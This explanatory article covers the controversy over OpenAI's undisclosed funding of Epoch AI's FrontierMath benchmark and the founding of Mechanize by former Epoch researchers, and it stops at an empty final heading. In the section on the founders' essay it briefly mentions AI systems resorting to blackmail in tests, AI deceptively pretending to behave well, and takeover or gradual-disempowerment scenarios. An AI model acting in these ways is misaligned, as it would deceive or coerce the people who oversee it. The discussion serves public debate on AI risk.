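# Mechanize and the dispute over Epoch AI's role and neutrality

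## Epoch AI, its funders and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence, tests AI models and forecasts the technology's progress. Governments, journalists, investors and AI companies use its figures. Its largest funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which funded Epoch's work out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible. Critics asked whether money meant for AI safety had instead sped up AI development, and whether Epoch could still be considered a neutral source. Epoch had just been through another dispute about its independence, over FrontierMath, a mathematics test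 for AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had paid for the test without the public or most of its contributors knowing, and Besiroglu had apologised.

### Founders, work and grants

Epoch grew out of a group of volunteers who began gathering data on hundreds of machine-learning models in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, did well enough that they set up an organisation that April. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists seven founders: Jaime Sevilla as director, Besiroglu as associate director, and Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Erdil and Barnett are not among them. The founders wanted to work out when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. They expected grantmakers,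 policymakers and technical researchers to use the answers.

Open Philanthropy was close to Epoch from the beginning, as both a funder and a collaborator, and one of its staff, Tom Davidson, advised the new group. In its 2022 impact report, Epoch counted 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and named a single grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy as its funding. It was then seeking $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023. Open Philanthropy granted it more than that in April 2023.

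Most of Epoch's work today is public. It publishes databases of AI models, chips, data centres and investment; test results for new models; and economic studies of automation's possible effects. The Economist, the OECD and the website Our World in Data featured its early work on compute. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paying clients, among them the British government's science department, Google DeepMind and the investment firm Bridgewater. The list gives amounts for donations but not for these contracts, so it doesn't show how much of Epoch's income comes from AI companies.

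Up to April 2024, by Epoch's dates, Open Philanthropy had made four grants:

| Date in Epoch's list | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support, over two years |

Together they come to $13,203,611. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* described Epoch as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI. For the 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy hoped Epoch would also help forecast the economic effects of advanced AI. It placed the grants in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but their stated purposes were measurement and forecasting, and did not include making AI systems safer or arguing for caution.

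The date of the fourth grant is in doubt. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, gives an award date of February 2025 rather than April 2024. The amounts agree to the dollar, so this is surely one grant with two dates. Epoch may be counting from the decision and the foundation from some later formal step, but neither explains the difference. The date matters a little to any argument about what the funder knew when it made the grant. In April 2024 nobody outside the project had heard of FrontierMath. February 2025 was a few weeks after Epoch's public apology over FrontierMath and two months before Mechanize was announced.

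### What a benchmark is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to score and compare AI models. Developers care about benchmarks partly because a record score is good advertising. They also use them internally to find out which of the many changes their engineers try improve a model. A benchmark stops being useful for this once models get nearly everything right, so hard benchmarks are more useful than easy ones, especially when models have already reached that point on the older ones.

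The scores are meaningful only if the answers stay out of the models' training data, because a model trained on a problem and its solution may reproduce the solution from memory. One common precaution is a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions the tester withholds from a developer to test that developer's models fairly.

Scientific American reported that in 2025 Epoch made contributors to the hardest tier of FrontierMath sign a nondisclosure agreement and communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and pick up the problems.

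FrontierMath dates from November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its original problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model submits a short piece of code that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point or nothing. It does not write a proof. This makes marking easy and objective, but it also means that anyone who has the list of answers can run the test at will.

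### From the launch to the apology

When FrontierMath launched, no model could solve more than about 2% of the problems. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and reported that it scored 25.2%. The same day Epoch added a footnote to its paper on the benchmark: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." This was the first public acknowledgement that OpenAI had any part in FrontierMath. The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could read the solutions.

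In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, that most of the mathematicians had believed only Epoch would use their work. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part had they known.

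Six people out of more than sixty cannot represent the rest, and at least one contributor had guessed who the sponsor was. Lionel Levine commented on LessWrong that it was clear from the beginning, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate. He thought the work did less for safety, relative to capabilities (making AI systems more able), than his other research did, and he drafted an e-mail to withdraw. He never sent it, and in hindsight was glad to have stayed. Someone who thought a good deal about AI companies could therefore guess the sponsor, but guessing is a poor substitute for being told, and Levine's unsent e-mail suggests that the information could have changed people's decisions.

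Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a different grievance. He had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on the dataset it was "game over for mathematicians", and six weeks after the launch OpenAI announced a score of 25%. He complained on a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, in a thread where Ericson and Rute were discussing the affair (*Open open benchmarks*, 2025). Jason Rute, an AI researcher who declared a conflict of interest, thought Buzzard had a point, since about a quarter of the problems turned out to be at olympiad or undergraduate level. Rute defended Epoch on the main charge. He wrote that it had made "a huge mistake", but that people had loosely trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train on other tests, and he saw no special reason to stop with this one.

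Besiroglu replied to the contractor on LessWrong within days, writing, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent about this partnership". He confirmed that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions, and said there was a verbal agreement not to use them for training. Meyer (2025) reported the story for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, whose title quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of claims about human-level AI. Marcus was describing OpenAI's presentation of o3, and he wanted an explanation of the deal from OpenAI more than from Epoch.

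By 24 January, Epoch AI had published a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It explained that Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. It had the problems and the solutions, apart from a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a harder batch.

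### The contract and the holdout set

Epoch's explanations are not quite consistent. Meyer reported that Besiroglu first said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In its later clarification, Epoch wrote that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only before the o3 announcement. But it also wrote that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

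Both statements can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. That would explain why the November paper had no acknowledgement, but not why so many mathematicians heard nothing. Epoch could still have told each of them that an AI company it could not name was sponsoring the work. It conceded as much when it wrote that its communication with them "should have been more systematic and transparent". The clarification does not settle whether Epoch could also have told them that the sponsor would hold their solutions, which was probably the more important fact for a contributor worried about helping an AI company.

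The holdout set did not exist in usable form when Besiroglu first cited it as a safeguard, and no holdout set played any part in o3's 25% result. In his first answer, Besiroglu used the present tense to describe a set "unseen-by-OpenAI" that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Meanwhile, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, was telling people that Epoch could not vouch for the o3 score until it had tested the model on "the holdout set we are developing". Epoch was still "finalizing" the set when it published its clarification.

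Glazer had promised that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems" and called the planned test "airtight", as Roger Montti reported in Search Engine Journal. But under the terms in the clarification, OpenAI would receive the text of all 50 holdout problems, but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve these problems, OpenAI could hire some too, and that no rival company would get the same advance look.

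Romer then called the arrangement a sham, which seems too strong. Withholding the solutions protects against accidents, such as an answer file ending up in a training run. It offers very little protection against a company that set out to cheat, because a small team could solve 50 problems of this kind in a few weeks. Rute was still confused days after the clarification, crediting Epoch with a set of problems that OpenAI "has never seen".

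The promise not to train on the data was verbal, and the clarification does not mention it, although it covers ownership, access and permissions point by point. Scholars have since treated the promise as established fact; the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that Epoch and OpenAI both stressed it. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3, and had downloaded the problems only long after freezing the training data. If he is right, the o3 score was not contaminated by training on the problems, but his account covers only those two models, and OpenAI kept its access afterwards.

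### How a test helps without training

Many of the critics never thought that OpenAI had trained on the problems. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post about the affair, argued that machine-learning research largely consists of trying things and seeing what works, so a developer that can run a good, hard test whenever it likes will find out sooner what works. In this process, which engineers call hill climbing, they build several versions of a model, score them all, keep the best one, then change it in several ways and score again. The problems shape the model without entering the training data, because the scores on them determine which versions are kept.

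Two things follow from this, and a little arithmetic shows the first. Suppose a company has twenty versions of equal ability, each with a one-in-ten chance on every one of 300 problems. Their scores will scatter around 10% by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The best of the twenty will on average score about 13%. If the company publishes that figure, it has overstated its model's ability by nearly a third and kept every promise about training. (A 50-problem holdout set would probably not expose this. On so few problems luck alone moves a 10% score by about four points either way.)

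The other effect is real progress. Where the versions do differ in ability, the test helps the company pick the better one, and the next model improves faster than it would have. This bothered people who had come to the project out of concern about AI risk. They could accept Epoch scoring each finished model once, which shows the public what current models can do, but giving OpenAI a copy lets it use the test to guide development. The LessWrong post adds a more specific worry, that OpenAI could use the solutions to check an automatic grader of reasoning steps, which would in turn help to train models. The post presents this only as a possibility and claims no evidence that it had happened.

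Another commenter gave what seems the best reply, which was that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and built a comparable test itself, so Epoch saved it little more than some time. The post's author largely agreed about the time saved, provided the mathematicians would have been equally willing to work for OpenAI directly. Levine's hesitation suggests that some would not have been. The effect on the pace of AI was therefore probably small, but part of whatever OpenAI gained came from people who thought they were working for someone else.

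### Epoch's test of o3 and the 2026 audit

Epoch published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), contrary to Romer's prediction that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess the model independently. The results were bad for OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the o3 model OpenAI had released by then scored about 10%.

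The gap is far too wide to be due to luck, but it does not show that OpenAI had lied. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, and a model that spends less computation on each problem will usually solve fewer of them. The low score is also some evidence that the model had not memorised the solutions. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) records that Epoch's standard private set held 290 problems at the time. The set was kept private from the public, but OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems. A model that had memorised those solutions should have scored far above 10%.

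The December figure, which OpenAI announced from its private test, still looks flattering because no model matched it on Epoch's own test for the next nine months. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that, by Epoch's measurements, no model from any company had reached 25% as late as September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 24.83% and o3 was fifth.

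On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The count rose after people checked the flags. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, a total of 147 out of 350 (42%), leaving 338. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. All the figures in the original dispute, including OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%, therefore come from a test with many errors, and are safer to use for comparison than as measures of what o3 could do.

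Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI. This is very probably the review that produced the new version. Epoch does not say so, but the year and subject match, and the May notice included the line "This project is supported by OpenAI". This time Epoch named the sponsor while the work was still going on. It lists one other 2026 item with OpenAI, a verifier (a program that checks proposed solutions) for a newer collection of unsolved mathematical problems. On its page about that collection, *FrontierMath*, Epoch openly offers access to verifiers for a fee.

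In the same year, Google paid for an evaluation on FrontierMath without getting a copy of the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch typed the hardest tier's problems into Google's system of that name and collected the answers itself. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. By contrast, OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems under the terms Epoch published with the corrected version in June 2026.

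## The charge that safety funding helped to create Mechanize, and the reply

On 17 April 2025, three months after the FrontierMath apology, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil introduced a company that would build "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" to automate the whole economy (*Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, 2025). They called the market "absurdly large" and estimated its size by adding up wages, which come to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They expected full automation to bring explosive growth and vast abundance, and they wanted it "as soon as possible".

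The product is a simulated workplace. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which draws on The New York Times, describes imitations of an office desktop, with software engineering as the first job to automate. An AI agent, a model that can click, type and run programs, repeatedly attempts a task there, such as fixing faulty code. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt. A method called reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The founders thought this practice would fix the weaknesses that kept AI out of ordinary jobs, such as losing track of a long plan.

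A simulated workplace has the same parts as a benchmark: a task, somewhere to do it and a way to score it. It is a benchmark if a tester only records the score, and training material if a developer feeds the score back into the model. Epoch's work was therefore much closer to Mechanize's than the term "research nonprofit" suggests.

The investors were Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; his business partner Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic; and Marcus Abramovitch. The blogger thezvi copied the original announcement into *You Better Mechanize*, and it also listed Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean's name is no longer on the company's page, which gives no reason for the change.

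Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so", according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Epoch shared the announcement on X and wished the founders luck, which some readers took for an endorsement. One of Epoch's directors wrote publicly of getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday, as TechCrunch reported in *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025). Wishing departing colleagues well is ordinary courtesy and weak evidence that Epoch endorsed the company. The overlap was more awkward, because for those weeks Epoch employed two founders of a company whose likely customers were the AI developers whose models Epoch tested.

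### What the donors paid for

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Barnett protested on the Effective Altruism Forum. The effective altruism movement uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Barnett wrote that a prominent member had publicly called him a sellout and a traitor simply because he had co-founded an AI startup.

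Michael Dickens, another forum user, answered that the offence was not the startup itself but that Barnett had taken money meant for AI safety and was now allegedly using what it had paid for to do the opposite of what the donors wanted. Dickens at first described those donors as people who wanted to slow AI down. Chris Leong, a fellow critic, objected that Open Philanthropy might only want to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding them up, and Dickens changed his wording to donors who wanted to use knowledge of the trends to make AI safer. The corrected charge is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any money having moved from Epoch to Mechanize. It requires only that donors worried about AI paid three researchers while they learned where the technology was heading and made their names.

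Barnett denied the literal charge. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that none of the philanthropic money he had received had gone into it. He added that the founders did not "plan on meaningfully making use of benchmarks, datasets, or tools" from his earlier jobs "in any substantial capacity". Leong pointed out that "meaningfully" could allow a lot. Barnett saw no point in continuing unless someone produced evidence that he had acted improperly. He was right about who had the burden of proof, but he could have ended this part of the argument by dropping "meaningfully". His statement also covers only plans and only his own previous roles, and it doesn't mention knowledge.

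Dickens was now concerned with knowledge, and wrote that he would be surprised if Barnett's understanding of AI trends had played no part in the decision to start an AI company. Barnett replied that nobody owes permanent loyalty to a former employer's past funders. One commenter thought a temporary obligation more plausible, because people often disapprove when someone takes one side's resources and soon afterwards works for the other. The commenter would still "probably acquit" Barnett of breaking such an obligation.

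That seems right about Barnett, who had never hidden his opinions. Another commenter observed that for at least two and a half years he had argued publicly and at length against slowing AI down. Any funder who minded could have asked Epoch about it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, granted that the founders had gained skills and reputation from Epoch's funders, but he considered this a "mutually beneficial trade" between people whose values partly overlapped, not a betrayal. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that they had discussed AI safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration. He didn't feel betrayed either, writing that "we were allies in one context, but no longer."

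Dickens himself ended up unsure whether Barnett had behaved badly. He shifted the blame to Epoch's founders, including Besiroglu, because he thought they had either misrepresented themselves or hired carelessly. This is the strongest remaining version of the charge, because Besiroglu had been associate director from the start. Whether it is true depends on what he and his colleagues told Open Philanthropy when they asked for money, which several people in the discussion admitted they did not know. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the group had clearly communicated safety priorities online, but the remark he quoted was Sevilla's and was only three months old.

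### Whether Epoch owed money back

Donors may have lost out even if nobody misled them. In early 2023 Epoch appealed on the same forum for money to cover its work up to September 2025. If its staff became less worried about AI risk in the meantime, as Sevilla has said he did, what Epoch told donors could have been true when it raised the money but out of date when it spent it. A commenter asked whether an organisation in that position should return the unspent money or pass it on to others. As an example, the commenter said that a progressive campaign group that turns moderate should not use progressives' money to promote its new politics.

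The example fits Epoch badly, as the commenter partly conceded. Donors to a campaign group pay for a political position, whereas Epoch's donors paid for data and forecasts, which they received. Another user asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had decided to concentrate on AI, should also refund its donors. If charities owed refunds after every honest change of mind, few could plan more than a year ahead. The argument would be much stronger if the grants had carried an explicit condition about Epoch's outlook, but the purposes Open Philanthropy published for them include no such condition.

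### Information shared in trust

Leong's own complaint was about the harm to everyone else. He argued that a forecasting organisation does better work if it employs people who disagree with one another and outsiders can talk to them freely. This works only if the staff who worry less about AI don't use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom". After Mechanize, he thought, outsiders would trust forecasters less, and organisations would have to hire more carefully. He called it "a massive burning of the commons". He also expected Epoch to find it harder to raise money, which has not happened.

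An Epoch employee replied that this attitude "feels like a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will of course use their knowledge for the purposes they think best, and that the safety community would be worse off relying only on forecasts from "card-carrying AI safety advocates". Leong agreed that screening recruits by opinion would have drawbacks. He wanted people to discuss a professional norm instead, perhaps something like the confidentiality of doctors and lawyers, though he admitted the comparison was imperfect.

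The comparison with a doctor is very imperfect, because a doctor's duty covers particular facts that a patient has confided, and nobody in the discussion named a fact that anyone had confided to Besiroglu, Erdil or Barnett. A wider norm, against using anything you learn from collaborators in ways they would dislike, would also restrict people who leave OpenAI over safety. One commenter asked whether those people should use their experience there only in ways that OpenAI would approve of, and most of Epoch's critics would surely want them to speak out. When the commenter pressed Leong to say what the misuse had been, he answered that the founders were "recklessly accelerating AI". That is an objection to the company's aim, and it would apply just as well to founders who had never worked at Epoch. People may still become more guarded on suspicion alone, but Leong gave no example of anyone who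 had.

### From testing AI to speeding it up

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring to see evaluation researchers "leverage their work on public goods to go accelerationist", meaning to favour faster AI development. People who fear AI build tests partly to learn early when a dangerous ability is arriving, but developers can learn from the same tests what to work on next. Ngo had already warned in December 2024, before Mechanize existed, that publishing tests of AI's ability to do AI research looked very much like what someone would do to speed it up.

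Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had not been part of the AI safety community. Ngo added a note saying so, but maintained that they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to hold, though their case was a less central example. Ngo's argument hardly depends on whether the founders belonged to the community. If good public tests speed up AI, Epoch was already speeding it up with FrontierMath. Mechanize would speed it up on purpose and for profit.

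People worried about AI disagreed about whether automating ordinary jobs was dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed the company as a possible step towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence. Ngo replied that he had seldom heard a company pitch a less specialised product. The announcement supports Ngo's view, since the company promises agents that can pursue long projects without clear criteria for success, work with others and change their priorities when something goes wrong. AI researchers need those skills as much as office managers do. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, raised the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI takes over economic and political functions without violence. He thought that automating everything with no answer to this risk was as unwise as rushing to superintelligence with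 no plan for controlling it.

Much of the dispute depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. According to the description of Patel's podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu did not expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until around 2045, and thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, implausible. thezvi, who disagreed with much of what they told Patel, allowed that speeding up practical automation could make sense if superintelligence is that far off. If it is near, Mechanize shortens the time left to prepare for it.

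### What passed from Epoch to Mechanize

There is no sign that money passed between Epoch AI and Mechanize. As of November 2026, Epoch's *Our funding* page listed Mechanize as neither a donor nor a paying client. The page leaves out donations under $70,000 and may leave out contracts under $30,000, so a small payment could be missing. In April 2025 Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks, but no licence between the two has come to light. A LessWrong user said that Open Philanthropy "basically" funded Mechanize, then backed down when another user asked for a source. The first user remembered a tweet, which they no longer had, about the founders doing closely related work while at Epoch. They agreed that it would be too strong to say the founders had definitely built the company there.

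The harder question is about a benchmark that Epoch planned and seems never to have published. In January 2025 a LessWrong commenter, flying buttress, noted that Epoch was hiring a technical lead for a benchmark of computer use, meaning how well AI operates ordinary software. The commenter suspected, without offering evidence, that OpenAI was paying for this one too. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, directed $200,000 to Epoch to pilot a confidential benchmark, through a platform that lets chosen people award grants. Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* records that he expected the pilot perhaps in spring and the full version in summer. It gives the benchmark's purpose as forecasting progress towards human-level AI, but doesn't give its subject, so this may or may not have been the computer-use project.

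Epoch later reviewed OSWorld, another group's computer-use benchmark, and concluded that it is hard to make one both realistic and rigorous. In 2026 its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still named computer use among the areas worth measuring. That year Epoch also published a job advert, *Researcher, Evaluations*, for someone to lead "a new effort" to test models on real office work. An organisation that already had a finished benchmark of this kind would probably not start again.

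The timing raises the suspicion that the people who built the project took it with them when they left. One critic on LessWrong had blamed Epoch for taking on computer-use tests at all, and for giving Besiroglu enough authority to steer it towards such work. But the project may have ended because it was difficult, or because the people who understood it had resigned, and nobody has shown that code, tasks or documents went from Epoch to Mechanize. Either the founders or Epoch could address the suspicion by explaining what became of the work.

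Most of Mechanize's pitch appears in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay Erdil and Barnett wrote for Epoch AI early in 2025. They disputed, on economic grounds, a prediction by several heads of AI companies that AI would matter most by speeding up science. They estimated that research and development added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, only about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per worker. The United States also spends some twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They reasoned that anyone who wants to create the most value should automate whatever the economy now spends most on.

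The essay and the announcement are similar even in their wording. In both, the authors reject the picture of AI as "geniuses in a data center" and name the same three missing abilities: agency, handling several kinds of input, and keeping track of a long context. In the essay, they also suspected that AI companies would profit more from building agents that browse the internet, operate commercial software and do standard white-collar tasks, and that these abilities would be more important to benchmark. Within months they had founded a company to supply the training material.

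So Epoch paid for at least some of the thinking behind Mechanize, presumably in part with Open Philanthropy's money. But it published the essay for anyone to read, including people who fear automation and would like warning of it. Donors who pay for public research can't easily complain that somebody acted on it. The founders did, however, leave with advantages that others lacked, since they had practice in this kind of analysis and had each other as collaborators.

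The reputation also came at least partly from Epoch, and even the founders' defenders accept that it helped. TechCrunch called Besiroglu a "famed AI researcher" in its headline and described his institute as well respected, a more favorable introduction than most new companies get. The evidence on contacts is thinner. Epoch AI disclosed in its FrontierMath clarification that Friedman had funded a pilot of that benchmark, so he had dealt with Epoch before he invested in Mechanize, its former staff's company. Founders often find investors this way, and nothing suggests that his earlier funding gained him anything beyond that contact. On recruitment, Epoch AI wrote in a job notice on the Effective Altruism Forum that several of its best hires had come through referrals from that movement, which helps explain why people there had counted its staff as allies.

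### The founders' answer to their critics

The founders kept the same aim after the reaction. In June 2025 Besiroglu told an audience in San Francisco that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", Tech Newsday reported. Some forum users thought the alarm was overdone regardless of what the founders wanted, because startups routinely announce enormous ambitions and most of them fail.

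That November, the founders replied at length to the charge that their work would destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had just appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream, and that a powerful enough system would kill everyone in pursuing them. The founders mainly object that no observation could count against this view, because if an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it is pretending. The founders write that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

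They also attack the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI model. They therefore expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. They also dispute that humanity has only one chance to get it right. They see a long middle stretch between an AI too weak to resist its makers and one able to defeat everybody. They place Microsoft in that stretch, because nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily conquer the world. Developers can notice and correct faults in AIs at that stage, as they did between OpenAI's early models and GPT-5.

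The point about iteration is the most useful one for a company that wants to move fast, and it drew the most direct reply. A LessWrong user agreed that developers are learning to align weak models a little better over time, but answered that they will still get only one critical try, because correcting a system too weak to win a fight doesn't show how it will behave once it could win. Another commenter thought the dispute over strange preferences was irrelevant, because a single human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous enough. The founders' own evidence gives this objection some support. They argue that the bad behaviour already seen in AI, such as blackmail in tests and antisemitic rants, is human rather than alien, but such behaviour would still be a concern in systems that companies intend to put in charge of all work.

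The founders chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, the most extreme of their critics. Barnett puts the risk of extinction quite low, and in a LessWrong post he estimated a less than 20% chance of doom this century. Someone who agrees with him can still share Kulveit's fear that people will lose their influence once nobody needs their labour. The essay does not discuss that fear, or the complaints about Epoch's donors. Barnett had once said that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum reacted to Mechanize like a cult. In January 2026 Vasco Grilo reposted the essay there because he liked it, and it earned 108 points.

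## What Jaime Sevilla said about AI risk and about Epoch

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, corrected a user of the Effective Altruism Forum who had mistaken him for one of Mechanize's founders, writing that he was neither leaving Epoch nor joining the company. But some critics found his opinions almost as worrying as Mechanize itself. He wanted AI development to go faster, partly for the sake of his parents and friends, and had said so before Mechanize existed.

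### What he had said by January 2025

In 2023 Sevilla worked on AI policy as well as forecasts. He helped coordinate Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking network concerned with global catastrophes, and announced that it had raised $95,000. The network planned, among other things, to engage with the European Union's negotiations on regulating the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Episode 37 of the podcast AXRP, an interview with Sevilla in October 2024, also covered existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

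Sevilla made his fullest statement in January 2025, in reply to a LessWrong user who had asked what Epoch was doing to make AI less dangerous. The user complained that Epoch's podcast had talked at length about AI replacing workers within five to ten years without hinting at any risk. Speaking for himself, Sevilla said he took the risks seriously and that getting evidence about them was "still a large motivation" for him. But he had become more sceptical over the previous two years because of how society had reacted to AI, what he saw while taking part in several risk evaluations, and progress that was more gradual than he had expected a decade earlier. He now worried less about a violent takeover than about a few developers controlling AI, and about how ordinary humans would hold on to any wealth in the very long run.

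In the same comment, he wrote that he "selfishly" wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and would accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" for that. He favoured slightly faster development, but said this made him very nervous because he thought his beliefs were brittle. In a post on X that month, he also called slowing AI down a mistake.

Sevilla said Epoch's managers had chosen not to discuss AI risk publicly or work on measuring it because they disagreed about it among themselves, thought the subject would put off people who doubted the risk, and found the evidence too weak to write about. The staff ranged from very worried to sceptical, and the more outspoken ones tended to be sceptics. He thought Open Philanthropy paid Epoch mainly for evidence to use in its own forecasts, and he had turned down topics its staff suggested. Some people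 he dealt with hoped that Epoch would first gain influence and then speak out about the danger, but he told readers not to expect this. He also wrote that Epoch would publish work that might "plausibly speed up AI development", including FrontierMath, for the sake of better evidence.

People who felt misled in April could therefore have read most of the bad news in January. Open Philanthropy made its last grant a few weeks after this comment, if Good Ventures' date is right.

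### The list of April 2025

Within days of the Mechanize announcement, Sevilla posted on X what he called a "full state dump" of his beliefs about AI risk. His median date for nearly full automation of society was 2045. He expected very significant benefits by 2030 and put the chance that AI would end up net bad for humans at 15%. He was not very worried about a violent takeover, but he was worried about concentrated power and the gradual disempowerment that Jan Kulveit had warned of. He opposed export controls and wanted governments to treat AI as a general-purpose technology that many groups develop, not as a weapon. On balance, he supported faster development.

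He also doubted that anyone would align AI robustly, that is, make its goals reliably match what people want. This seems to conflict with his lack of worry about a takeover. An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably from before Mechanize, helps to explain it. Sevilla wrote that nearly every agent other than himself was "misaligned" with him, in the sense that he would not want it to dictate everything. He feared a future in which AIs that care about humans fall behind AIs that don't, perhaps because caring is a handicap in competition, or because the first system to pull ahead happens to be indifferent. He called both unlikely but possible. In such a future, humans could end up with no one to represent their interests even if no one attacked them.

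Sevilla told the other forum user that he did not want to be replaced by a human or an AI, and that he wanted to keep some relevance in the future. But his former colleagues Besiroglu and Erdil seemed to thezvi "very clearly happy" to hand AIs control of almost all real resources. In thezvi's reading, Sevilla cares about safety, fears concentrated power most, and has substantial reasons to want AI sooner.

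Sevilla's January and April statements are largely consistent. They seem to conflict when only the first substantive sentence of the January comment is quoted, as Oliver Habryka did after the Mechanize announcement. The scepticism, the worry about concentration and the wish for speed all came a few lines later. Sevilla could consistently take a 15% chance of a bad outcome seriously and still think that going slower would do more harm than good. He did sound surer in April, when "slightly faster" had become "faster" and he no longer expressed nervousness. The one apparent reversal is probably a slip. In January he wanted development to happen in a "less distributed way", but in April he supported distributed development. He most likely meant "less concentrated" in January, since he had just named concentration as a worry.

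### The hundred-year delay

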